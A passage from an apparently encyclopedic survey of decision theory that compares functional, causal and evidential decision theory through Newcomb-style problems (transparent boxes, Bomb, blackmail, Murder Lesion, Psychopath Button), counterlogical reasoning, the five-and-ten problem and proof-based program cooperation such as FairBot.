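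Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. They add that binding oneself takes foresight and can be expensive, whereas an FDT agent acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, without that expense. They also expect a correct theory to recommend its own use. Under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT for predictions not yet made but keep using it for those already made. Simon Burgess and Joyce accept this consequence and hold that it can be rational to want different things at different times.

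William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) offers a way to accept both judgements by separating the standard that makes an act right from the procedure an agent should use to choose acts. The winner of a chess game is whoever delivers checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly and should follow rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. Similarly, some people might do more good if they did not reason as utilitarians, even if utilitarianism were true. MacAskill proposes a "global" version of CDT, which judges acts, characters and rules separately by their causal effects. Defecting against one's twin can then be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. On this view, the argument from wealth is about which disposition to have and has no bearing on which act is rational.

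Abram Demski, who defends theories of FDT's kind, replies in a comment on MacAskill's post that carefully distinguishing between levels does not remove the conflict. In many of these problems, CDT and EDT would both choose FDT to handle later decisions, while FDT would choose itself. Demski thinks that the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should select the best acts. He also suggests that FDT judges the output of an algorithm given certain inputs, rather than an act or a whole character. A LessWrong post from July 2026 that links to MacAskill's proposes in its title to reframe such theories as "commitment theory".

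Yudkowsky and Soares's own example shows that a disposition can be worth having without making the resulting acts rational. If a predictor rewards people who choose alphabetically, you would earn more by becoming one of them, but nobody thinks that alphabetical order is a good reason for a choice. They reply that this predictor rewards a method, while Newcomb's predictor rewards an act. That reply is reasonable, but it does not explain why an act should be rational *because* a predictor would have rewarded it.

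Schwarz describes another way to become someone who does well: changing what one cares about. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he observes that if a prisoner cared about her twin's sentence as much as her own, keeping silent would never be worse than confessing and would sometimes be better. If a blackmail victim were proud enough to prefer ruin to surrender, refusing would maximise his causal expected utility. Schwarz would design a successful agent for a world like ours by giving a CDT agent such concerns. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise. A commenter called James objects that this abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for reaching them, and so leaves no standard for comparing decision theories.

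### When the agent can see the forecast

FDT's advice is harder to accept when the agent can already see what the predictor did. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss two such problems. The first comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in a desert, and death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy.

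Once the agent is safely in the city, paying gains her nothing, so CDT and EDT both tell her to keep the money. If she is clever enough to foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay. An FDT agent pays. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time about honest and dishonest passengers alike, the average losses are:

- agents who would pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990
- agents who would not: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

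The second problem, from Gary Drescher, is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts the million in box B if the predictor expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. If the agent does see both boxes full, CDT and EDT tell her to take everything. The equilibrium theorist gives the same advice, because the agent's opinion about the contents no longer depends on what she expects to do.

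An FDT agent leaves the $1,000. She does not doubt that the million is there. But, as with the letter in XOR Blackmail, she uses what she sees to identify which output she is choosing. Her procedure has one output for the input "full" and another for the input "empty". She has seen a full box, so she is choosing the first. If that output were "take both", the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty, and the agent would have run the other part of her procedure. On seeing an empty box, she would take the $1,000. Her two options when she sees a full box are therefore worth:

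- leaving the $1,000: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- taking both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An agent who sees that the box is full and decides on that basis would compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes, but agents who reason this way seldom see a full box. An EDT agent who understood this would pay to be blindfolded before she could see inside. An FDT agent would have no reason to pay, because seeing a full box would not lead her to take both.

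Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the two problems are equivalent, and they suspect that people judge them differently because death in a desert is vivid and cheating a rescuer seems immoral. But the problems are alike only once the hitchhiker has reached the city. The hitchhiker talks to the driver before the driver decides, so a causal agent who could bind herself during that conversation would have a causal reason to do so. The agent in front of the boxes may never have had such an opportunity.

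Schwarz finds it peculiar that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by considering only situations in which the agent does not perform it. With a perfect predictor, for example, an agent who considers taking two full boxes imagines a case in which she never sees them full. Schwarz concludes that FDT cannot be a version of CDT with an unusual view about what would happen if the agent acted differently, because it is trivially true that if she were to take two full boxes, she would be taking two full boxes.

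Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT agents imagine impossible situations, but think that causal agents do too. In a deterministic world, an agent can perform only one act, but a causal agent still has to imagine performing the others. They describe these imagined cases as notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses to choose but does not believe.

### Bomb

MacAskill presents a case in which an agent who chooses this way dies. She must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to see which box she would take. If the simulation took the right box, the predictor put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor made mistakes only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying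 that she had predicted the agent would take the right box and had therefore put the bomb in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left box, which contains the bomb. If her decision procedure were to output "left", the simulation would almost certainly have output "left" too, so there would have been no bomb and she would have saved $100. On these figures, FDT recommends the left box unless burning to death is worse for her than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

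MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what each option would bring her should choose the one that brings her most. FDT already violates this constraint when it recommends leaving $1,000 in a transparent box. In both cases, the recommended policy does badly in the situation the agent can see but better on average across the situations she might have been in. In Bomb she loses her life and the benefit is only $100, but the predictor is so reliable that the average still favours the policy.

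Demski defends the recommendation by interpreting FDT as seeking the highest expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has seen anything. As Bomb is described, agents who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it. He compares someone who complains about the one exception to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. He adds that a description of a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they handle that whole process.

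MacAskill anticipated the appeal to prior probabilities and objected that it would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus and have since found that you prefer hummus. By your original probabilities, avocado is the better choice. Demski answers that we should apply those probabilities to policies, and that the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better than "always choose avocado". This answers the sandwich example, because what you learn about your tastes does not depend on how you would respond to it. The comparison with the gambler is less convincing, because a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, while the agent who sees the bomb can still pay $100 and live.

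Another commenter on MacAskill's post asks what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would take the left box, as any sensible agent would, because doing so was safe. The real agent who sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor made a mistake. Her response to the bomb did not influence the prediction, so even an updateless agent, who chooses policies by her prior beliefs, pays the $100.

If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Neal's 2026 argument for one-boxing relies on the same uncertainty, but here a selfish agent should go right, because a simulated agent loses nothing by either choice and a real one burns if she goes left. The commenter admits that updateless decision theory cannot give this answer, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent. He considers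 this a problem for applying the theory to humans, who plausibly care about themselves in this way, but not necessarily for applying it to an artificial agent built without such values.

### A one-dollar blackmail and an inherited choice

In the first of Schwarz's own cases, published in 2018, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay her $1 once. She predicts people's responses extremely reliably but not infallibly, and you are certain you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because if you were the kind of person who refuses, she probably wouldn't have blackmailed you. Schwarz asks how that is relevant when she already has blackmailed you.

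James points out that FDT recommends paying a small enough demand if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. If ruin would cost you $1,000,000 and she demands $1, refusing has the lower average cost only if she blackmails fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where the demand is $1,000, an FDT agent pays if the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.11% of refusers, because refusing would cost $1,100 on average. Schwarz accepts this, but he needs only one possible blackmailer who is reliable enough that FDT requires you to accept ruin to save a dollar.

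A reader commenting under Schwarz's post quotes a second reply, from the LessWrong user dxu, who argues that the person considering the threat might be the real victim or a hypothetical one whose reaction the blackmailer is imagining, and that her decision whether to pay determines which she is. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He sees what dxu probably means but finds no argument that it matters to rational choice.

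A commenter called D moves the problem to everyday life. In Schwarz's reconstruction, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday. On Friday she asks him to give back $9, which she has no way to take from him. She convinces him that before paying on Monday she worked out what FDT would recommend he do on Friday. If it had recommended keeping the $9, she would have paid him only $10. Under FDT, Fred therefore compares $11 for returning the $9 with $10 for keeping it, and he hands over the $9 even though he already has the $20.

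In the other case, Procreation, you are deciding whether to have a child. You know that having one would make your life miserable, but you would much rather live miserably than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance you would not exist. FDT therefore recommends having a child.

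Schwarz gives no figures, so the ones here are made up. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to you, a life with a child 70 and non-existence 0. Suppose also that there is an even chance that you would not exist if it were rational under FDT to remain childless. Under FDT you should have the child, because that is worth 70 and remaining childless has an expected value of 50. But you do exist, so your actual alternatives are worth 70 and 100, and under CDT you should remain childless.

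FDT's defenders object that the story is inconsistent. Your father could have faced the same choice only if his father had, and so on back. The chain has to begin with an ancestor whose existence did not depend on this reasoning, and he would have had no children. James argues that your father's situation must therefore have differed from yours in some way that breaks the connection between the two decisions. Schwarz replies that he said only that you have *reason to believe* your father faced the same choice. The case then still seems possible, since FDT advises agents on the basis of their beliefs, which may be mistaken. But this reply weakens the case as evidence about success, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best only where the agent's beliefs are accurate.

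A different commenter says that the comparison is unfair because the payoffs depend on the agent's decision theory. Remaining childless leads to a good life for a CDT agent, but to never existing for an FDT agent. Causal theorists give the same reply about Newcomb's problem, with the sides reversed.

### Whether a neutral measure of success remains

The two sides agree about who earns what in these problems but compare different people:

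| | Transparent boxes | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone who enters the problem | Leaving the $1,000 averages $990,010; taking both averages $11,000 | Going left means a death once in 10²⁴ cases; going right nearly always costs $100 |
| People who have seen the same contents | Taking both earns $1,000 more | Going right costs $100; going left means certain death |

FDT does better in the first row and CDT in the second. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to be in them. He thinks selfish causal agents generally beat selfish FDT agents by that test, though he admits he can't prove his test is the better one. Demski's test, which uses the probabilities that define the problem, corresponds to the first row.

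Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in every "fair" problem, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They concede that they cannot yet define fairness exactly. For example, if someone punishes everybody who acts as a copy of an FDT agent would, the punishment depends only on behaviour, yet FDT agents always lose and others may win. They regard this game as unfair to FDT and would like to compare it with an equivalent game that uses a copy of a CDT agent, but they have no general method for finding such equivalents. Schwarz adds that each theory can interpret "depends on" in its own way. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the outcome depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control.

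Asking which theory parents would want their child to follow does not settle the question either, because, as MacAskill observes, the answer depends on what the world is like. If the world burned followers of FDT at the stake, parents would want their child to follow almost any other theory.

Causal theorists can propose their own measure. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a two-boxer who concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth an agent creates in the long run, rather than the wealth she has. If creating wealth means adding to what one would otherwise have had, with the contents of the boxes held fixed, a two-boxer creates $1,000 that a one-boxer leaves behind. But a one-boxer will not agree to hold the contents fixed, so this measure assumes the causal answer, much as averaging over everyone assumes the one-boxer's.

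We can still test each theory by its own standard. CDT does badly on this test in Oesterheld and Conitzer's adversarial offer, but both theories pass it in Newcomb's problem. After choosing, a two-boxer still thinks she chose the better option, and so does a one-boxer who follows FDT.

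## Lesions and character traits: correlation without a predictor

Even when nobody has predicted a choice, it can be evidence about something the agent cannot change, because a single trait may influence both. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, an early version of his 2007 article, Egan (2005) uses such traits to build problems with the structure of Death in Damascus, with a brain lesion or a personality trait in place of Death. This change makes little difference to equilibrium CDT, which requires only the correlation. FDT is harder to apply, because a lesion does not model the agent's decision procedure.

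### Egan's case against causal decision theory

Egan begins with a standard objection to EDT. Susan would enjoy smoking, and she knows that smokers get lung cancer more often only because one condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. EDT implies that she should not smoke, although refraining would not protect her. CDT implies that she should smoke, and so does FDT if her decision procedure does not affect whether she has the condition.

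In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. She has practised, and thinks she would hit him if she shot. But most people who shoot have a lesion that inclines them to murder and spoils their aim at the critical moment. Egan values a hit at 10, a miss at −10 and not shooting at 0. Mary doubts she will shoot, so she doubts she has the lesion, and shooting has the higher causal expected utility. Egan thinks it would be irrational for her to shoot, because she can confidently expect that shooting would turn out worse.

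Egan makes the same complaint about a time traveller who wants to save a document from the fire at the library of Alexandria. She is competent and well equipped, so she may think she would prevent the fire if she tried. But she knows that the fire happened, so any attempt to prevent it will fail. She should smuggle the document out beforehand, but CDT, as Egan reads it, may recommend trying to prevent the fire. Egan offers no replacement for CDT.

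Armendt replies that Egan takes CDT's initial recommendation to Mary and applies it after her beliefs have changed. By the time she expects to miss, CDT recommends not shooting. Armendt also doubts the intuition that refraining is the only rational choice, which he attributes to stopping after one step of deliberation. If Mary took another step, she would notice that people who refrain usually lack the lesion, and shooting would look better again. Joyce suspects that loss aversion and Egan's framing of the case also contribute to the intuition. Egan reports that some people do not share his intuition about Mary, and he relies more heavily on a second case, Psychopath Button.

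### Murder Lesion at equilibrium

In Joyce's version of the story, the agent has a gun aimed at a despot and cares only about whether shooting would improve life in her country. She is a random member of a population in which 20% have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those who lack it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
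|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Let l be her probability that she has the lesion. Shooting is worth −30l + 10(1 − l), or 10 − 40l. At her starting probability of 20%, this comes to 2, so shooting looks better than refraining.

That result is evidence about the lesion. In the population, 16% have the lesion and shoot, and 8% shoot without having it, so two thirds of shooters have the lesion, compared with one in 19 of those who refrain. As the agent becomes more inclined to shoot, she should therefore think it more likely that she has the lesion, and Full Information requires her to take this into account before she acts. Deliberation settles when 10 − 40l = 0, at which point she is 25% confident that she has the lesion.

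Her probability of shooting is a different number. If p is that probability and she keeps trusting the figures for shooters and refrainers, then

(2/3)p + (1/19)(1 − p) = 1/4

so p = 9/28, or about 32%. Neither act is ratifiable. If she has decided to shoot, shooting is worth −16.7, and if she has decided to refrain, shooting would be worth 7.9. Joyce permits her to do either, since both are worth 0 at equilibrium. An EDT agent refrains, because she uses the −16.7.

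### The average loss when the correlation is strong

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares consider a nearly perfect correlation, where almost everyone who shoots has the lesion and almost nobody who refrains has it. The equilibrium probability of the lesion is still 25%, because it depends only on the payoffs, but the agent's probability of shooting is now about 25% too. She then loses 30 a quarter of the time and averages −7.5, whereas agents who never shoot average 0. Levinstein and Soares find it irrational to do predictably worse than those agents.

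The calculation assumes that she shoots with her equilibrium probability. Joyce doesn't require this, and an agent who always refrains satisfies his theory and loses nothing. The figure may still be a fair forecast for agents who behave as if they were randomising, but it cannot be the average for Joyce's whole population. Only 20% of people have the lesion, so if nearly all shooters have it and nearly all refrainers lack it, about 20% shoot and the average is about −6. (With his original frequencies, an agent who shot with her equilibrium probability of 32% would average about −5.4.)

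Joyce's discussion of regret contains an answer that applies however strong the correlation is. He calls a regret warranted if it would remain appropriate once the agent knew all the relevant facts about the world. At equilibrium, the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that she has the lesion, in which case she would lose 30 by shooting and be right to regret it. She thinks there is a 75% chance that she lacks it, in which case she would lose 10 by refraining and be right to regret that. Weighted by their probabilities, both losses come to 7.5.

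A stronger correlation makes her more confident, after she shoots, that she has the lesion, but it doesn't make shooting more dangerous, because shooting doesn't cause the lesion. Joyce thinks that before she chooses, she should not fully trust the beliefs that would later make her regret her choice, since she would form them whether or not she had the lesion.

This is the same causal defence given for two-boxing, so a reader who rejects it in Newcomb's problem will reject it here. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever argument Newcomb's problem already provides against CDT. That seems right about the average loss, but Egan's cases also involve instability, which Newcomb's problem lacks.

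### Automatic shooters and abstainers

One might expect to get FDT's verdict by replacing the agent's act with the output of her procedure in the causal graph for Murder Lesion. An arrow would then run from the lesion to the output but not back, and FDT would give the same unstable values as CDT.

Levinstein and Soares reject this graph. FDT's output for given inputs is a mathematical fact, so a lesion cannot alter it. If the lesion makes people more likely to shoot, it must do so by some route that bypasses FDT. Joyce does not say what that route is, so Levinstein and Soares call the case underspecified and offer one way to complete it.

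In their version, everyone has one of two built-in tendencies. A person with the first shoots automatically with probability y, and a person with the second abstains automatically with probability y. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − y, the person does what FDT recommends. The lesion affects which tendency a person has:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to shoot | x | 1 − x |
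| Tendency to abstain | 1 − x | x |

FDT's recommendation matters only to people who are not acting automatically. These people are equally common among those with and without the lesion, so 20% of them have it. Compared with abstaining, a recommendation to shoot therefore gains

(1 − y)(0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y

This is positive unless y is 1, so FDT recommends shooting. The advice is stable because the 20% does not depend on what FDT recommends.

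The model also covers strong correlations. The proportion of people who shoot differs between the two groups by (2x − 1)y, which is never more than y. If people with the lesion shot 99 percentage points more often than those without it, y would have to be at least 0.99. That would leave almost nothing for the agent's reasoning to decide, and following FDT's advice could gain at most 0.02.

A causal agent could use the same explanation. If she could tell that she was not acting automatically, she would put her chance of having the lesion at 20% whatever she was inclined to do. She would value shooting at 2 and shoot, and her decision would be stable. Her choice differs from the one FDT recommends only if she treats her inclination to shoot as a possible sign of the lesion.

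Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who abstain, but attribute this to factors outside an FDT agent's control. In Joyce's population, shooters average −16.7. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens their complaint about the equilibrium agent's average of −7.5, because she has no control over the lesion either.

### Which people the frequencies describe

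Joyce's frequencies provide a test of this model. Suppose first that FDT recommends abstaining. Then only automatic shooters shoot, and the figures require:

- with the lesion: xy = 0.8
- without the lesion: (1 − x)y = 0.1

Adding the two equations gives y = 0.9, and so x = 8/9. The model fits. But FDT recommends shooting, and if everyone who is not acting automatically takes that advice, the equations become:

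- with the lesion: xy + (1 − y) = 0.8
- without the lesion: (1 − x)y + (1 − y) = 0.1

If everyone in the model follows FDT whenever they can, the two shooting rates sum to 2 − y. Joyce's frequencies of 80% and 10% sum to 0.9, which would require a probability y of 1.1, so the model cannot produce them under that assumption. With x = 8/9 and y = 0.9, following FDT would raise the shooting rates from 80% and 10% to 90% and 20%.

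The frequencies must therefore describe people who mostly decide in some other way, though a few may follow FDT. People who are not acting automatically are equally common in both groups, and only 10% of those without the lesion shoot, so people who shoot on FDT's advice can make up at most 10% of the population. For example, if x = 1 and y = 0.7, 30% of people are not acting automatically, and the model fits if a third of them follow FDT and the rest abstain.

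This does not change the verdict, because an FDT agent in the minority still gains 2 − 2y by shooting. But Joyce's story treats her as a random member of the population, and she no longer is one, because she knows something about how she decides that sets her apart from most of the people the statistics describe. Unless she might be acting automatically, those statistics give her no reason to think she has the lesion.

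Equilibrium CDT has a similar difficulty. If everyone in Joyce's population started with the same beliefs and deliberated to equilibrium, everyone would end up 25% confident of having the lesion, although only 20% have it. Since they would all reason the same way, no one could learn from her reasoning whether she has the lesion. An agent's inclination is evidence about the lesion only if inclinations differ between people who have it and people who don't.

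Joyce's wording also suggests a different mechanism. He describes the lesion as strengthening people's nerve, so it might act after the decision. Suppose anyone may decide to shoot, but only 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it can then pull the trigger. The expected value of deciding to shoot is

0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4

In this version, FDT recommends abstaining. So does CDT if the agent's options are decisions, because the people most able to carry out a decision to shoot are those who will miss. The frequencies are the same as before, provided everyone in the population they come from decided to shoot. Levinstein and Soares say that the correct answer can depend on how the story is completed, and that they know of no version that is a problem for FDT. They may be right, but an agent who knows only Joyce's percentages cannot tell which answer applies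 to her.

### Psychopath Button

Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be better without them, but he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. Egan finds that almost everyone thinks Paul should not press it.

In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz values pressing at −90 if Paul is a psychopath and at 10 if he is not, and doing nothing at 0. If q is Paul's probability that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 10 − 100q. Pressing looks good while Paul is confident he is not a psychopath, but becoming inclined to press makes him less confident. At equilibrium q is 10%, and Schwarz concludes that Paul should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press.

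This assumes that nobody who refrains is a psychopath, which does not follow from the claim that only psychopaths press. If Paul thinks 5% of those who refrain are psychopaths, his equilibrium probability of pressing falls to about 5%. If he thinks more than 10% are, pressing looks worse than refraining regardless of what he expects to do, so under CDT he should not press.

Levinstein and Soares think that equilibrium CDT comes close to the right answer here, though the agent may still press with a small probability. On Joyce's view, she may even choose to press outright. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed objects that an agent who is indifferent between two acts but 90% sure of one seems to have given up her agency. Schwarz answers that someone with two equally good options may settle on one and then confidently expect to take it. He also accepts that agency may be reduced in unstable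 problems, where a process below conscious reasoning selects the act and the agent controls only its probability.

Ahmed's main argument is that CDT really recommends that Paul press the button. In this argument, the original button is called A, and there is a second button, B, that also kills all psychopaths. Paul must pay a small fee to press B, but pressing it is not evidence that he is a psychopath.

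1. If Paul can only press B or do nothing, he should press B, since he is confident that he is not a psychopath.
2. If he must press A or B, CDT tells him to press A, which saves the fee whether or not he is a psychopath.
3. So CDT should also prefer pressing A to doing nothing.

Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on the other options, because they affect what Paul expects to do. When Paul must press A or B, he can foresee that he will press A, so he becomes confident that he is a psychopath and values pressing A at −90. When he can do nothing instead, pressing A is worth 0 at equilibrium. Paul's beliefs differ between the two comparisons, so Ahmed can't combine them. If all three options are available, Paul should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press A.

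FDT can reach the ordinary verdict without an equilibrium. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath consists in how a person would act in various circumstances, which her decision algorithm determines. An arrow then runs from her algorithm to her psychopathy as well as to her act. If her algorithm output "press", she would be a psychopath and would die, so she always refrains. They accept that she was born either a psychopath or not, and that pressing a button cannot change how she was born. But what she would do with the button is one of the dispositions she was born with.

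They mention in a note that someone could instead treat psychopathy like their version of the lesion, as a condition that bypasses a person's reasoning and partly controls her behaviour. They do not work out what follows, but the verdict can reverse. Suppose 1% of people are psychopaths, both in the whole population and among those who are not acting automatically. With Schwarz's payoffs, an FDT agent who is not acting automatically then values pressing at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−90) = 9, so she presses. If that became common, however, many non-psychopaths would press, and Paul would be wrong to think that only psychopaths do. His belief fits this model only if few people follow FDT or if their reasoning seldom determines what they do.

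The word "psychopath" fits both models. If the button kills everyone who would press it, then whether it would kill an agent depends on the output of her procedure. If it kills everyone with a gene that happens to be common among people who press, then whether it would kill her doesn't depend on that output, because her procedure has no influence on her genes. Ordinary psychopathy lies between these two cases. It involves a tendency to do certain things, but a single choice about an unusual button is a very small part of that tendency and may not be enough to make someone a psychopath.

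Psychopathy might also consist in what a person cares about. It would then affect the utilities her decision procedure uses, and if she already knew her own values, deciding to press would tell her little more about herself. Levinstein and Soares prefer XOR Blackmail to the Smoking Lesion as an argument against EDT partly because the Smoking Lesion requires the smoker to be uncertain about her own desires. Psychopath Button faces the same objection if psychopathy consists in desires.

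In equilibrium CDT, the agent's equilibrium is the same whether the button detects a disposition, a gene or a set of values, as long as she cannot change whether she is a psychopath and pressing is equally strong evidence that she is one. FDT recommends refraining if her condition depends on her output, and may recommend pressing if it does not.

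## Whether dependence on one's own algorithm can be made precise

In Psychopath Button, FDT's advice changes with what we count as depending on the output of Paul's decision procedure, and FDT's proponents have no general rule for deciding this. Levinstein and Soares concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full statement of the theory needs a theory of counterlogicals (suppositions that contradict logic or mathematics), which they do not supply. They also do not supply the measure of similarity between algorithms that it needs so that a predictor's imperfect model of an agent can still depend on what she decides. They think the right answer is clear without either in every case they discuss.

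### Supposing that a function returned a different value

Suppose an agent's procedure returns "one-box" in Newcomb's problem. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to ask what would happen if it returned "two-box" for the same inputs, which is as impossible as a sum having two different answers.

The standard account of such conditionals comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. To judge "if I had dropped the glass, it would have broken", we consider the possible worlds most like ours in which I drop it and check whether it breaks there. If the antecedent is true in no possible world, there is nothing to check, and the conditional counts as true whatever its second half is. So if the agent's procedure returns "two-box" in no possible world, it is true both that box B would be empty if it did and that box B would be full. Schwarz adds in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the box would contain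 a round square. He notes that mathematicians reason in the same way when they suppose that there is a largest prime and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. An agent who relied on such conditionals could not rank her options, because each would lead to every outcome.

Some philosophers therefore add impossible worlds to the account, but they must then decide which impossible world is most like ours. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that if one sum came out differently, all of mathematics would be different, and so would the laws of nature. He imagines the result as a world without atoms or anything of value. But FDT needs a world in which the procedure's output and the forecast change and almost everything else stays the same.

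Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function, which seems to avoid impossible suppositions. Her actual function, d, goes through a list of others, finds the one that would do best in her place, and copies its choice. But the predictor forecast what d would do, so replacing only the agent's function leaves the forecast unchanged, and one-boxing loses its advantage. To make the forecast match the new function's choice, she has to suppose that everyone who modelled d found it behaving like the new function, which is again an impossible supposition.

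Some proponents of FDT regard the difficulty of making this dependence precise as technical rather than philosophical, since people seem to manage this kind of reasoning. Mathematicians can work out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a forecast would change if her procedure returned something else. But the mathematicians do not know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent who has finished her calculation knows what her procedure returns and must still be able to evaluate the alternative.

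Schwarz also doubts that an agent's degrees of belief would still be probabilities when she supposes that her procedure returns something other than what it really returns. She would presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails the procedure's real output, so she would be certain of some premises and reject what follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is also covered by a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler constraints on preference. Schwarz's objection undermines this claim because the theorem assumes that beliefs stay coherent under supposition.

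It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes that her procedure returned a different act in one problem may keep fixed what it returns in another. If she may not, Schwarz points out, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

A program that reads "if I did this, I would get that" as an ordinary logical conditional can make a very simple mistake. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a program that can take either $5 or $10. It knows its own code, which instructs it to search for proofs about what each choice would yield and then make the choice with the higher proven payoff. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument goes as follows:

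1. If the program finds a proof of P, it takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. If it takes the $5, P is true. The first half is true because the program gets $5, and the second half is true because the program does not take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this by examining its own code.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
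5. A proof of P therefore exists, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

The program's conclusion that it gets $0 if it takes the $10 is true, but only because it never takes the $10. A comment about *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the result to using the "if" of logic as a counterfactual "if".

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a LessWrong post, objects that the existence of a proof may be very different from the program finding it, depending on how the program searches. If the program first proved that taking the $10 bill pays $10 and taking the $5 bill pays $5, it would take the $10. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that this will probably happen in simple cases, but that the program is more likely to find a spurious proof first as its surroundings become more complicated. One reason, according to *Embedded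 Agency*, is that spurious proofs can be short and do not get much longer when the world is harder to predict.

A possible fix is to make the program take every act occasionally. Under the "chicken rule", it immediately takes any act that it has proved it will not take, so it can't consistently prove that it will leave the $10. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a version for programs that use probabilities. They take each act with a small probability and learn from what happened when simpler versions of themselves took that act.

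These experiments can mislead the program if they have effects of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example as an objection to EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100, and very rarely a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. She then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she nearly always takes the $1, she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her, and then she loses a net $900. An EDT agent who believes this keeps taking the $1.

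Another proposal is to trust only the conditionals with short proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against Scott Garrabrant's version of this idea. In its example, a program chooses between two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they are not. Action 2 yields 5. The program takes action 1 only if the axioms prove that action 1 yields 10. The axioms are presumably consistent, so intuitively action 1 would yield 10. But if the axioms proved this, the program would take action 1, the axioms would prove that it does, and together these results would prove the axioms consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only inconsistent axioms of this kind can prove their own consistency. The axioms therefore prove that the program gets 0 if it takes action 1, so it takes action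 2 and gets 5.

Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. If both players are FairBot and can search enough proofs, they cooperate, by reasoning much like steps 3 to 5. Nobody has to stipulate that one player's choice depends on the other's, because each program proves from the code that the other will cooperate.

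Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that two copies of a similar program, each limited to proofs of a certain length, still cooperate once the limit is high enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is an open problem to find an explicit limit above which two copies of FairBot cooperate, and to determine whether that limit grows polynomially with the length of the programs. These results require players who can read each other's code, which human agents and their predictors cannot do.

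### Whether two processes run the same algorithm

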